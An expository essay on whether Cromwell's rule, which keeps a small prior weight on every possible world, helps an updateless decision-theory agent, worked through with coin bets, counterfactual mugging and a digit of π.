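# Does a small prior weight on the true world protect an agent that never updates?

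## Cromwell's rule and agents that choose a policy once

Cromwell's rule is a principle of Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes something. The rule is to give probability 0 only to logical falsehoods and probability 1 only to logical truths. Everything else gets a probability in between, however close to 0 or 1. Following the rule has little downside for a Bayesian, who revises probabilities as evidence comes in, because evidence can raise the probability of a true hypothesis from almost 0 to almost 1.

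Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), concerns an agent that does not revise its probabilities in this way. The agent uses its initial probabilities to choose a complete plan of action, then follows that plan whatever it observes. It is much less obvious how Cromwell's rule could help such an agent.

### The rule and the reason for it

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave Cromwell's rule its name. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, proposed adding the rule to the usual axioms of probability. Under the rule, if a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them gets probability zero. The name refers to a letter Oliver Cromwell wrote in 1650 to persuade the Church of Scotland not to back the return of Charles II. He asked the churchmen to "think it possible you may be mistaken", as quoted in Understanding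 Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*.

In his best-known example, Lindley advises leaving a small probability, such as one in a million, that the moon is made of green cheese. If you gave it zero probability, you would not change your mind even if an army of astronauts returned with samples of the cheese. Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis, then divided by the overall probability of the evidence. If the old probability is zero, the new one is also zero, and it stays zero however many times you update.

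Lindley exempted logic from Cromwell's rule. Most people would say the millionth digit of π has about a one in ten chance of being a 7. A long enough calculation shows whether it is, and the right probability is then 0 or 1.

An agent can break Cromwell's rule without being inconsistent, so Lindley had to add the rule as a separate requirement. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, describe a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. When he fails his preliminary exams, he applies Bayes' rule, but because he gave zero probability to being anything less than brilliant, he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to see the depth of his ideas. He may satisfy all of the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice and still be deluded. A small initial doubt would have let him correct his belief. Suppose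 he had given a probability of one in a thousand to being ordinary, and an ordinary student is fifty times as likely to fail an exam as a brilliant one. Two failures would then have brought the odds to about 2.5 to 1 in favour of his being ordinary.

A model that looks harmless can also assign zero probability to something that may be true. Lindley describes a scientist who watches a long string of ones and zeros and is certain that each digit is the result of a fair toss. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist still gives a one in the next place a probability of one half. Giving some probability to every possible bias fixes this, but the forecast then stays near one half for a string that strictly alternates, although anyone can see the pattern. Letting each digit depend on the one before it fixes the alternating case but fails on a string that repeats the triplet 011. Each model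 fails because it completely ruled out the kind of pattern that the string follows.

Lindley's practical answer was to work with a simple model that has probability near 1, reserve some probability for alternatives, and drop the model when the data count against it. Someone who widens the set of alternatives as far as possible ends up with a broad prior, which spreads weight over a very wide class of possibilities, such as everything a computer program could generate.

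### What one in a million buys an updater

An updater is an agent that revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule and acts on the revised ones. Suppose an updater believes that a coin is almost certainly fair, with a one-in-a-million chance that it has two heads. The coin does have two heads, so every toss comes up heads, and each of these results is twice as probable as it would be with a fair coin.

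The sum is easiest in odds, the ratio of the probability that a hypothesis is true to the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The odds that the coin is two-headed start at 1 to 999,999 and double with every head. Ten heads multiply them by 1,024, which raises the probability of a two-headed coin to only about 0.1 per cent. Twenty heads multiply them by 1,048,576, which makes the two hypotheses about equally likely. After 27 heads, the probability of a two-headed coin is above 99 per cent. After 40, the probability of a fair coin is about one in a million.

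A much smaller prior would not have changed the result much. Dividing the prior by a thousand adds only ten heads to the number required, so a hypothesis that starts at one in a billion reaches even odds after 30. The number of observations needed grows with the logarithm of the improbability, so tiny weights are enough for an updater, even on hypotheses it hardly believes.

Jaynes (1995), *Elementary Hypothesis Testing*, works through a case with three hypotheses. An inspector draws widgets from a box that came either from a machine that makes one defective widget in six (probability 10/11) or from a worse one that makes one in three (probability 1/11). If those are the only two possibilities, fifty defective widgets in a row push the odds on the one-in-three machine to about 10¹⁴ to 1. No sensible person would believe that, because a machine that makes one defective widget in three would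 almost never make fifty in a row.

Jaynes then added a third hypothesis, that the machine has broken down and makes 99 per cent defective widgets, and gave it a prior of one in a million. For the first few draws, the probability of the one-in-three machine rises almost exactly as before. It peaks after about seven defective widgets and then falls. The breakdown hypothesis has a probability of roughly 37 per cent after ten defective widgets and roughly 63 per cent after eleven. Jaynes captioned his graph of this "a Dead Hypothesis (C) is Resurrected". The recovery takes only eleven draws because a defective widget is nearly three times as likely from a broken machine as from the one-in-three machine, and nearly six times as likely as from the one-in-six machine.

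Small weights also come with a guarantee that holds for any stream of data. Score a forecaster by log loss: if the forecaster gave probability q to what then happened, the penalty is ln(1/q). A forecast of certainty that comes true costs nothing, a forecast of one half costs 0.69, and a forecast of zero for something that happens costs infinitely much. Now let a Bayesian forecast with a mixture, the average of what all the hypotheses predict, weighted by their prior probabilities. If the true hypothesis has weight p, the mixture gives any sequence of data at least p times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it, because that hypothesis is one of the terms in the average and the other terms cannot be negative. Taking logarithms,

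total log loss of the mixture − total log loss of the true hypothesis ≤ ln(1/p)

When p is one in a million, the right-hand side is about 13.8. This limits the total penalty for starting out almost certain of something false, no matter how much data follows. Leike (2016) derives the averaged form of the bound in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

The two-headed coin comes as close to the limit as anyone could ask, since the true hypothesis predicts every toss perfectly and has no losses of its own:

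| Heads so far | Probability of two heads | Mixture's total log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 20 | 51% | 13.1 |
| 27 | 99.3% | 13.8 |
| 40 | 99.9999% | 13.8 |

The forecaster pays nearly all of the bill in the first twenty tosses and almost nothing afterwards.

The same reasoning limits the number of wrong guesses. If the true hypothesis fixes every symbol in advance, then each time the mixture's best guess is wrong, it must have given the right symbol a probability of one half or less. Every wrong guess therefore at least halves the probability that the mixture gives to the whole sequence so far, and that probability can never fall below p. With a weight of one in a million, the mixture can make at most 19 wrong guesses. When the data are partly random, the bound is less simple, but Leike restates a theorem, proved by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in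 1962, that covers any mixture giving the true hypothesis positive weight. With probability one, such a mixture's forecasts of the entire future converge on the true ones, and the size of the weight affects only how long that takes.

All of this concerns forecasting, and acting is harder even for an agent that updates. Leike also proves that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior can make a Bayesian agent misbehave drastically, even if it updates perfectly and gives every computable environment some weight. A forecaster sees the data whatever it predicts, but what an agent sees depends on its actions. If its prior implies that any departure from routine would be ruinous, it may never collect the evidence that would correct that prior. So the 13.8 limits how bad the predictions can be, but not how much an agent can lose by acting on them.

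### Choosing a whole policy in advance

An updateless agent plans everything at the start, an idea older than updateless decision theory. In Savage's theory, a person chooses among "acts". Gilboa and colleagues note that Savage, partly caricaturing his own argument, described an act as a strategy that one adopts once and for all before being born.

Three definitions make this exact. A world is one complete way things might be, including how the surroundings respond to whatever policy the agent has. The prior weight of a world is the probability that the agent gives it before any evidence. A policy is a complete plan, which assigns an action to every history of observations the agent might have. An agent that will see either a dark sky or a clear one, and can take an umbrella or leave it, has four policies to compare. An agent that will watch twenty coin tosses and then answer a single yes-or-no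 question has 2 to the power 1,048,576 of them, a number with more than 300,000 digits. The rule for choosing among them is nevertheless short:

choose the policy π that maximises Σ p(w) × U(w, π)

Here the sum runs over all worlds w, p(w) is the prior weight of w, and U(w, π) is the utility the agent gets in w if it follows policy π. An updateless agent finds the best π and follows it, whatever it later observes.

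Dai arrived at this by asking how an AI's decision algorithm should choose its output if it knows its own source code. He posed the question on the web forum LessWrong, where members had been discussing paradoxes about existing decision theories. In his proposal, the algorithm starts with a list of programs, any of which might be the universe it is in. When it receives an input, it works out how each program would run for each output it could return, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility.

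The algorithm never eliminates programs. Some programs never give it this input and don't depend on its answer in any other way. They contribute the same amount to the total whichever output it picks, so it can ignore them, and Dai points out that there is no need to set their probabilities to zero and rescale the rest. In many problems, the algorithm therefore behaves just as an updating agent would. The behaviours differ when a program never gives the algorithm this input but still depends on what its answer would have been. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent loses a coin toss and must decide whether to pay, given that a predictor would have rewarded an agent that pays on losing if the toss had gone the other way.

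Dai's first version chose an output for each input separately, and he soon found a fault in it. *Updateless Decision Theory*, LessWrong's reference entry, illustrates the fault with a coin flip. The agent sees how the coin landed and then asks for either $10 or $20, but it gets nothing if its request differs from the one it would have made had the coin landed the other way. If it considers each case alone and expects that it would ask for $10 in the other case, then asking for $10 looks best in this one too. An agent that compares whole policies asks for $20 in both cases, because that policy is worth $20, while asking for $10 in both is worth $10 and any mixed policy is worth nothing.

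The corrected version, UDT 1.1, is the one that matches the rule above. As McAllister describes it in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before it receives any input, and stores the best mapping. It then chooses each action by looking up the current input in that mapping, without repeating the calculation.

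The main reason to want such an agent is that it keeps to the plans it would have made in advance. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would sometimes commit early to a different choice from the one it makes when the moment comes. The LessWrong entry gives the example of Alice, who warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once Bob has stolen something small, revenge would only hurt her further, so if she weighs her options then, she lets it go. If Bob can foresee this, the warning won't deter him. If Alice is instead someone who would follow through, she may hardly ever have to, because Bob seldom steals from people like that. Judged from the start, her policy of taking revenge can therefore be the better one.

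An ordinary agent could get the same benefit by committing itself beforehand, but it would have to foresee every such situation. An updateless agent behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make. This also appeals to AI designers because a dynamically inconsistent system has a reason to rewrite itself, which is risky.

The drawback of this steadiness is that the agent can never decide to rely on its evidence more than its original plan specified. An agent that updates can increase the weight of a hypothesis that started with a small one, and every figure in the coin table depends on that growth. For an updateless agent, a world that started with a weight of one in a million still has that weight in the sum after forty heads, or after forty thousand. If the agent is actually in that world, can so small a weight still help it?

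## An ordinary bet after many observations

A small prior weight can help an updateless agent as much as it helps an updater if the decision is an ordinary bet. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 90 per cent of the time. The agent gives the fair coin a weight of 0.999 and the biased coin a weight of 0.001. After it watches 40 tosses, a bookmaker offers it a bet that wins $100 if the coin is biased and loses $100 if the coin is fair. If the agent declines, it gets nothing. Let each dollar count as one unit of utility.

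### The bet with and without updating

Suppose 36 of the 40 tosses come up heads. The probability that a biased coin produces any particular sequence with 36 heads is 0.9³⁶ × 0.1⁴, or about 2.25 in a million. For a fair coin, it is 0.5⁴⁰, or about 0.9 in a trillion. The likelihood ratio is about 2.5 million. An updater multiplies its prior odds of 1 to 999 by that ratio, gets odds of about 2,480 to 1 that the coin is biased, and takes the bet.

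The updateless agent never calculates those odds. It treats each combination of a coin and a full sequence of tosses as a separate world, so the 0.001 is the total weight of about 1.1 trillion biased-coin worlds. Only two worlds contain the sequence it has just seen. The biased-coin world has a weight of 0.001 × (2.25 × 10⁻⁶), or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁹, and the fair-coin world has a weight of about 9.1 × 10⁻¹³. If the policy is to bet after this sequence, the agent gains $100 in the biased-coin world and loses $100 in the fair-coin world. Nothing changes in any other world, because the agent sees a different sequence there. The weighted gain is about 2,480 times the weighted loss, so the best policy is to bet after this sequence.

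The agent has not raised any world's weight. The world with the biased coin and this sequence was always very improbable, but the only other world where the agent would see the same sequence is far less probable.

The same comparison settles every other entry. Each head that turns into a tail divides the ratio by nine:

| Heads in 40 tosses | Weight of biased coin with one such sequence | Weight of fair coin with the same sequence | Ratio | Best entry |
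|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.005 | Decline |
| 32 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.38 | Decline |
| 33 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹² | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.4 | Bet |
| 34 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 31 | Bet |
| 36 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 2,480 | Bet |

So the best policy is to bet after 33 heads or more. A biased coin reaches 33 heads about 96 per cent of the time, and a fair one about once in 47,000 tries. If the coin is biased, the agent will almost certainly win its $100, even though it never gave biased coins a total weight above one in a thousand.

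At the start, the agent values the whole policy at only about 9.4 cents, because it thinks it will probably never see the sequences after which it would bet. But declining after those sequences is worth nothing, so the agent still chooses the policy that bets. If the biased coin had started with a weight of one in a million, the agent would have needed at least 36 heads before betting. A biased coin produces that many about 63 per cent of the time, and a longer run of tosses would make up for the smaller starting weight.

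### Why the plan splits into separate choices

The two agents also agree in many other problems, as long as those problems have no cross-world dependence. A problem has cross-world dependence if the payoff in one world depends on what the policy would do in another, at a history that never occurs in the first. The coin bet has none, because the agent's payoff in a world depends only on that world and on the action it takes after the tosses it sees there.

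Write h(w) for the history that occurs in world w, and u(w, a) for the payoff in w if the agent takes action a. Without cross-world dependence, the utility of policy π in world w is just u(w, π(h(w))). Now sort the worlds into groups, one for each history:

expected utility of π = Σ over histories h of [ Σ over worlds w where h occurs of p(w) × u(w, π(h)) ]

Each entry π(h) appears in one bracket and no other. The agent can therefore find the best policy by maximising each bracket separately.

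The action that maximises a bracket is also the one an updater would choose. Let P(h) be the total prior weight of the worlds where h occurs. Dividing each p(w) in the bracket by P(h) gives the probability that an updater assigns to w after seeing h. The bracket is therefore P(h) times the updater's expected utility. P(h) doesn't depend on the agent's action, so as long as it is above zero, it doesn't affect which action is best.

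Statisticians have long relied on this result. Goldstein, in *Statistical Decision Theory*, proves it as the "Bayes rule theorem", with losses in place of utilities. Minimising the expected loss separately for each possible set of data gives the best complete rule for turning data into decisions. A statistician deciding how large a sample to buy has to evaluate the whole rule before seeing any data, much as an updateless agent does.

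The split also makes planning manageable. Instead of comparing 2 to the power of 1.1 trillion policies, the agent can make 1.1 trillion choices between two actions. Only 41 of these choices are distinct, because only the number of heads matters.

Having several decisions to make does not by itself break the agreement. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, the LessWrong user AlephNeil explains that a player can update as usual and work backwards from the last decision if the game is certain to end, the player never forgets anything, and every event is either chance or the player's own move. If the payoffs from different moves add up, each decision is a separate problem. Forgetting causes trouble because a forgetful player may be in the same state of information twice in one game, and so use the same entry twice without knowing it.

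The other source of trouble is what AlephNeil calls "telepathic robots", mechanical parts of the world that respond to the player's strategy whether or not the player ever carries it out. Suppose the bookmaker is one of these, and before the first toss he reads the agent's policy and charges a dollar, in every world, if that policy would ever bet. The entry for 36 heads now costs money in worlds where 36 heads never come up, so the brackets no longer separate. The policy is worth 9.4 cents, less than the certain charge of a dollar, so the updateless agent will decline even after 36 heads, though an updater that has just seen them will still bet.

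### Dynamic consistency

Economists call an agent dynamically consistent if its later choices match its plans. In *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, Galanis (2019) pairs dynamic consistency with a second condition, consequentialism, which is unrelated to the moral theory of the same name. An agent is consequentialist if its preferences after learning something do not depend on its past actions, on payoffs it has missed, or on events that did not happen.

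*Conservative Updating* (Kovach 2021) illustrates dynamic consistency with someone who favours coal power but concedes that alternative energy would be better if climate change is happening. If she then learns that it is happening, dynamic consistency requires her to switch. Kovach is interested in people who don't. His conservative agent ends up with a belief partway between its old one and the one Bayes' rule recommends. Suppose such an agent sees our 36 heads and gives its old belief a share of 60 per cent. It will put the probability that the coin is biased at only about 40 per cent, and it will turn down a bet that it would have planned to take.

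The agent at the far end of Kovach's scale ignores the evidence altogether. It still thinks the coin is fair with probability 0.999, so it declines after 36 heads too. An updateless agent doesn't behave like this, though people sometimes imagine it does. Its policy can have a different entry for every sequence. Fair-coin worlds with other sequences have most of the prior weight, but they don't affect the entry for this one.

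The derivation above shows that an updater keeps to its plans. The converse is also true, and Ghirardato (2002) proved it in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, in a setting where the agent's probabilities come entirely from its own preferences. As Kovach states the result, an agent that maximises expected utility both before and after learning something is dynamically consistent and consequentialist if and only if it updates by Bayes' rule. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, add that the proof needs some regularity conditions and information that forms a partition, which means that the possible observations divide the worlds into groups that don't overlap and the agent learns which group contains its world. The 40 tosses form a partition because every world contains exactly one sequence.

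An updateless agent is always dynamically consistent, but it is consequentialist only in some problems. When the bookmaker reads its policy, the agent declines the bet after 36 heads because of what would happen in worlds where it sees something else, which consequentialism forbids. In the original bet, the agent satisfies both conditions and bets just as an updating agent would.

Economists also assume no cross-world dependence, though they don't call it that. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, define dynamic consistency so that it compares the chosen plan only with alternatives that give the same results if the event in question does not happen. They justify this with the example of someone who divides a fixed budget among bets on various events. Once one of the events has happened, this person would have done better to put everything on it, but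 the original plan wasn't a mistake, because the extra money would have had to come from the other bets. A shared budget can therefore link what the agent gets in different worlds, even without predictors or telepathic robots.

With that definition, Hanany and Klibanoff prove that Bayes' rule is the only dynamically consistent way for expected-utility maximisers to update that does not vary with the available options. Most of their paper is about agents that do not maximise expected utility. For these agents, the agreement can fail even if no payoff depends on what the agent would do elsewhere.

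Their example is an urn with 120 balls, 40 black and 80 red or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent can bet on black or on red to win a dollar, and either bet also wins if the ball drawn is yellow. It considers a range of probabilities for red, from 1/4 to 5/12, and judges each bet by its worst case. At first it prefers to bet on red, because red and yellow together have a probability of exactly 2/3, while black and yellow together might have one as low as 7/12. Then it learns that the ball is not yellow and applies Bayes' rule to every probability in its range. The worst-case chance of winning is now 4/9 for black and 3/7 for red, so it switches to black.

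The plan does not split here because the worst case for a whole plan is not the sum of the worst cases for its parts. Grünwald and Halpern (2014) point out in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* that this kind of conflict cannot arise for an agent with a single probability distribution. They treat the agent as playing against a bookie who picks the least favourable distribution from the set. Whether he picks before or after the agent's observation matters, but if the set contains only one distribution, the two games are the same. An updateless agent that maximises a weighted sum under one prior therefore avoids this problem.

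### Where a small weight is not enough

Suppose the agent had been certain that the coin had either two heads or two tails, and then it saw 39 heads and a tail. Every world with that history has a weight of zero, so the bracket for that history equals zero whatever the agent does. The updateless agent's policy still has an entry for this history, but its prior doesn't rule out an entry that stakes all its money on a terrible bet. An updater is no better off, since it would have to divide zero by zero to apply Bayes' rule. Requiring dynamic consistency would not help either, because it doesn't restrict beliefs after an event of probability zero. *Inertial Updating* (2023) counts this as a major drawback of the standard model.

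Any positive weight breaks the tie, even 10⁻³⁰. If only one world contains the history, the agent will act there exactly as if it were certain of that world, because the entry makes no difference in any other world. This is the most that Cromwell's rule can do for an updateless agent. Suppose instead that the agent gives zero weight only to the biased coin. A fair coin can produce any sequence, so the agent has a definite best entry for 36 heads, which is to decline, and it will decline however many heads it sees.

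Usually, though, other worlds contain the same history, and the evidence may be false in some of them. For example, the agent might hear about the tosses from someone who might be making them up. Noor and Yang study agents that doubt their information in this way, and show that such an agent can still be a Bayesian, with a prior that includes other accounts of where the signal came from. Their example is an email in which a colleague asks for money, a request so unlikely to be genuine that the reader suspects a scam.

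In our case, the prior might give some weight to worlds where the coin is fair and the reporter invents a sequence with exactly 36 heads, choosing evenly among the 91,390 possible ones. If these worlds have a total weight of one in a million, the odds still favour the biased coin by about 200 to 1, and the agent bets. If their total weight is one in a thousand, the same as the biased coin's, the odds are nearly 5 to 1 against the biased coin, and the agent declines. This is because an honest reporter with a biased coin would get exactly 36 heads only about a fifth of the time, while the liar always reports 36. An updater with the same prior would make the same choice in each case.

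A small weight also gives little protection against irreversible choices that the agent makes before seeing the evidence. Suppose that before the first toss, someone offers the agent $1 in exchange for a promise to pay $500 if the coin turns out to be biased. The agent's history is still empty, and an empty history occurs in every world, so the agent weighs the biased coin's 0.001 against the full 0.999. The expected cost of the promise is 50 cents, so both kinds of agent accept. If the coin is biased, both lose $499, and they learn this from the 40 tosses too late to back out.

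Deciding not to watch the tosses can be a choice of this kind. Galanis proves that one half of dynamic consistency amounts to never preferring less information to more, so neither agent would refuse to watch for free. Both would decline the bet and get nothing if they hadn't seen the tosses, and under their prior, seeing them makes the bet worth 9.4 cents. But if watching costs ten cents, neither agent will watch, not even the one that updates. If the coin is biased, both then miss an almost certain $100.

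Limited memory, in contrast, can hurt only the updateless agent if, like McAllister's version, it stores its whole policy. A table with one bit for each sequence of 40 tosses would take up about 137 gigabytes. This policy can be shortened to "bet after 33 heads or more", but not every policy has such a short summary. Suppose the agent declines by default and can store only 10,701 exceptions. The value of an exception is proportional to the weight of the worlds where the agent would use it, so the agent keeps the most valuable ones, which are the 10,701 sequences with 37 heads or more. After 36 heads it finds no exception and declines, while an updater, which only needs to store the number of heads, takes the bet. With this shortened policy, the updateless agent wins its $100 in only about 42 per cent of cases where the coin is biased.

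An agent could avoid this by storing its prior instead of its policy and working out each policy entry only when needed. Without cross-world dependence, it would then need to consider only the worlds that contain the history it has seen, and would compute the same sum as the updater.

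## Counterfactual mugging with an unequal coin

Counterfactual mugging is the best-known problem in which cross-world dependence makes an updateless agent and an updater choose differently. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov imagines a predictor called Omega, which never lies or predicts wrongly. Omega tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 after tails. The agent had no warning of the game and will never meet Omega again.

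After tails, paying the $100 gains the agent nothing. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing is worth zero. Someone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, but Nesov's agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that an agent refuses if it follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, or evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world. An agent that follows updateless decision theory pays.

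Philosophers call the view from before the toss "ex ante". *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes taking this view as considering what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time. For an updateless agent, the prior stands in for that earlier time.

### The price of a world with little weight

A fair coin hides how much depends on the prior. Let the world where the coin lands tails have weight p and the world where it lands heads have weight 1 − p. Call the payment c and the prize M, and let each dollar count as one unit of utility again. Paying is the better policy when (1 − p) × M is greater than p × c, or in other words when

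c < ((1 − p)/p) × M

With a prize of $10,000, the limits are:

| Prior weight of tails | Most the agent will pay after tails |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | $10 |
| 99% | $101 |
| 90% | $1,111 |
| 50% | $10,000 |
| 10% | $90,000 |
| 1% | $990,000 |
| One in a million | About $10 billion |

An agent that never updates and gave tails a weight of 1 per cent will pay up to $990,000 for a prize of $10,000 that it now knows it won't get. Inspecting the coin, watching a recording of the toss or questioning witnesses won't change its decision. An agent that updates would pay nothing in the same position.

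In the bet on the biased coin, the agent could ignore worlds with other sequences after a run of heads, because their payoffs did not depend on what it did after that run. Here, the policy's choice on tails also determines the payoff in the heads world, where the agent never sees tails, so the heads world keeps its full weight in the sum. Worlds without Omega drop out because they are worth the same whether or not the agent pays, so only the ratio of the heads world's weight to the tails world's weight matters.

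A policy sacrifices a world when it accepts a loss there because the weighted gain elsewhere is larger. The protection threshold is the smallest prior weight at which the best policy stops sacrificing a given world. In this game the threshold for the tails world is M/(M + c), where M is the prize in heads and c is the payment in tails. For Nesov's $100 payment it is about 99 per cent, so the agent keeps its money only if it starts out nearly certain of tails. For a payment of $990,000 and the same prize, the threshold is 1 per cent. An agent that gave tails no weight would pay any amount. Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving a possible world zero weight, ensures a limit, but at a weight of one in a million that limit is about $10 billion.

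The same thing can happen without a superhuman predictor. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an equivalent card game. Alice draws a card that is either High or Low, and she may show it. Bob, who can't see her but is good at working out how she thinks, then states a probability that the card is High. Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars. If she would show a Low card, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High.

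Suppose only one card in a hundred is Low. If Alice always hides her card, Bob puts the chance of a High card at 99 per cent, and she loses 98 cents whatever she holds. If she shows Low cards, she loses nothing on those and a full dollar on High ones, or 99 cents on average. Hiding is slightly better on average, so an updateless Alice hides even a Low card, losing 98 cents to save 2 cents in the world where she drew a High card.

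### How much the true world can lose

The limit in Omega's game is a case of a general inequality. Let t be the true world, with prior weight p. Let π* be the policy that the updateless agent follows, and π_t the policy that would have been best for t alone. Because π* has the highest expected utility of all policies, π_t can't have a higher one. Writing out both sums and collecting the terms for t on the left gives

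p × [U(t, π_t) − U(t, π*)] ≤ Σ over other worlds w of p(w) × [U(w, π*) − U(w, π_t)]

The bracket on the left is what the agent loses in the true world by not having the policy that suits it. The other worlds have a total weight of 1 − p, so the right-hand side is 1 − p times the average gain in those worlds, with each world counted in proportion to its weight. Dividing by p,

loss in the true world ≤ ((1 − p)/p) × average gain in the other worlds

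No tighter bound holds in general, because Omega can ask for an amount as close to the limit as it likes. But if no other world gains from the loss, the right-hand side is zero and the true world loses nothing, however small its weight.

How much the inequality guarantees depends on how large the gains elsewhere can be. Suppose every utility lies between 0 and 1. The average gain is then at most 1, so the loss is at most (1 − p)/p. This limit is about 0.11 if p is 90 per cent and about 0.01 if p is 99 per cent. If p is one half or less, the inequality guarantees nothing, because (1 − p)/p is at least 1 and no loss can exceed 1 anyway.

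An agent that never updates can lose everything even when its prior gives the true world almost half the weight. Suppose that after tails, refusing to pay gives a utility of 1 and paying gives 0, while after heads, the agent gets 1 if it would have paid after tails and 0 otherwise. If tails has a prior weight of 49 per cent, paying has an expected utility of 0.51 and refusing has 0.49. The agent therefore pays, and if the coin landed tails, it gets 0, the worst possible outcome.

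An updater that gives the truth a weight p of one in a million has a total forecasting penalty of at most ln(1/p), or 13.8, while (1 − p)/p is 999,999. These numbers can't be compared directly, because the first is a limit on the penalty for bad forecasts and the second is a limit on lost utility. An updateless agent could use its prior to issue the same forecasts as the updater and still pay Omega. The updater can also lose by its actions, since it misses $10,000 if the coin lands heads, even if it was certain of heads from the start.

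The agent can also gain in a world to which it gave little weight. If the coin is reversed, so that heads has a weight of 1 per cent and tails 99 per cent, the most the agent will pay is $101. It will therefore still pay Nesov's $100, for an expected profit of $1. If the coin then lands heads, the agent collects $10,000 because it would have paid had the coin landed tails.

An updateless agent will risk a payment for a prize in a world of weight q only if the prize is more than (1 − q)/q times the payment. If q is one in a million, a prize of $10,000 is just enough to make the agent risk one cent. A small weight can therefore help an updateless agent even without evidence, as long as the stakes in the unlikely world are high enough.

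### The same toss every week for ever

Many people who would pay Omega once become less sure when the game is repeated. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a version in which Omega returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would instead have given the agent $10,000 in each week that the agent would have paid after tails. Demski suspects that heads will feel like a real possibility for the first few weeks, but that by the hundredth week the agent may feel foolish for giving up so much money for the sake of a world that never existed.

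An updateless agent keeps paying. Its policy has a separate entry for each week, which affects only that week's $100 loss after tails and $10,000 gain after heads. Both worlds still have a weight of one half, so paying is worth $4,950 in the hundredth week, as in the first. Demski discounts later money to keep the total over infinitely many weeks finite, but this reduces the loss and the gain by the same proportion. If tails had started with a weight of 1 per cent, the agent would pay up to $990,000 every week.

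If a new fair coin were tossed each week for a hundred weeks, an agent that always pays would lose money overall only if every toss landed tails, which has a probability of less than one in 10³⁰. With a single toss for all the weeks, the agent loses with probability one half, and more weeks only make the loss bigger.

When Demski published the essay, Wei Dai replied that he saw nothing wrong with how updateless decision theory handles the repeated game. Another commenter calculated that over fifty more years of life, at $100 a week, the agent would pay $260,000 after tails and receive $26 million after heads, and concluded that the deal was still good. The commenter's only worry was whether to trust someone who doesn't mention future payments at the outset. A third commenter thought the game was no different from one in which Omega comes once and asks for a recurring payment.

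The arithmetic in that last reply seems right to me, and it means expected value gives no reason to pay once and refuse later. Demski accepted that the repeated game mainly persuades people who already share the intuition behind it.

Demski also describes a rule, Eventual Learning, under which the agent would eventually stop paying. The agent acts updatelessly, but from a prior updated on its older observations, and every observation eventually becomes old enough to count. If the delay is a year, the agent pays for 52 weeks, a total of $5,200, and then takes the toss into account and refuses. If a new coin were tossed each week, it would keep paying, because the latest toss would always be too recent to count.

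In the heads world, the rule reduces the agent's payout from $26 million to $520,000, because Omega foresees that the agent will stop and pays out for only 52 weeks. Judged before the toss, the rule is bad, and an agent that could rewrite itself at that point would want to remove it. Demski doesn't fully endorse the rule either, and uses it mainly to show that updateless agents can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad.

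### A digit of π instead of a coin

Demski suggests that anyone still willing to pay should replace the coin with a binary digit of π, which makes one of the two outcomes logically impossible. Lindley exempted logical truths from Cromwell's rule because calculation can settle them, but an agent that chooses its policy before calculating the digit has to give some weight to both values.

The LessWrong user cousin_it set out an argument in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) that such an agent should pay even after doing the calculation. In the example, an AI has to write a program that will face Omega. If the millionth digit of π is even, Omega will ask the program for $100. If the digit is odd, Omega will pay $10,000, provided that the program would have paid had the digit been even. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to.

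The AI only has to decide whether the program pays when asked. This amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI thinks the two are equally likely, so it takes the bet. The program will have to pay when asked, even though the answer will by then be as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. If an AI should act as it would want its successor to act, then it too should keep its original weights on mathematical statements forever.

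One commenter objected that the game makes no sense. If the digit is odd, Omega has to know what the program would do after verifying that the digit is even, but a program that checked correctly would find that it is odd. Another commenter suggested that Omega could check the code that calculates the digit separately from the code that decides whether to pay. A reply developed this into a rule. Omega would look for the shortest proof that "the digit is even" implies "the program pays" and the shortest proof that it implies "the program refuses", then go by whichever proof is shorter.

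This works only if the digit is hard to calculate. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if there is a very short proof that the digit is odd, both implications also have short proofs. According to a further reply, an agent that found the fact obvious from the start would never have agreed to pay. So a mathematical coin has to be hard enough that the agent is unsure about the result when choosing its policy.

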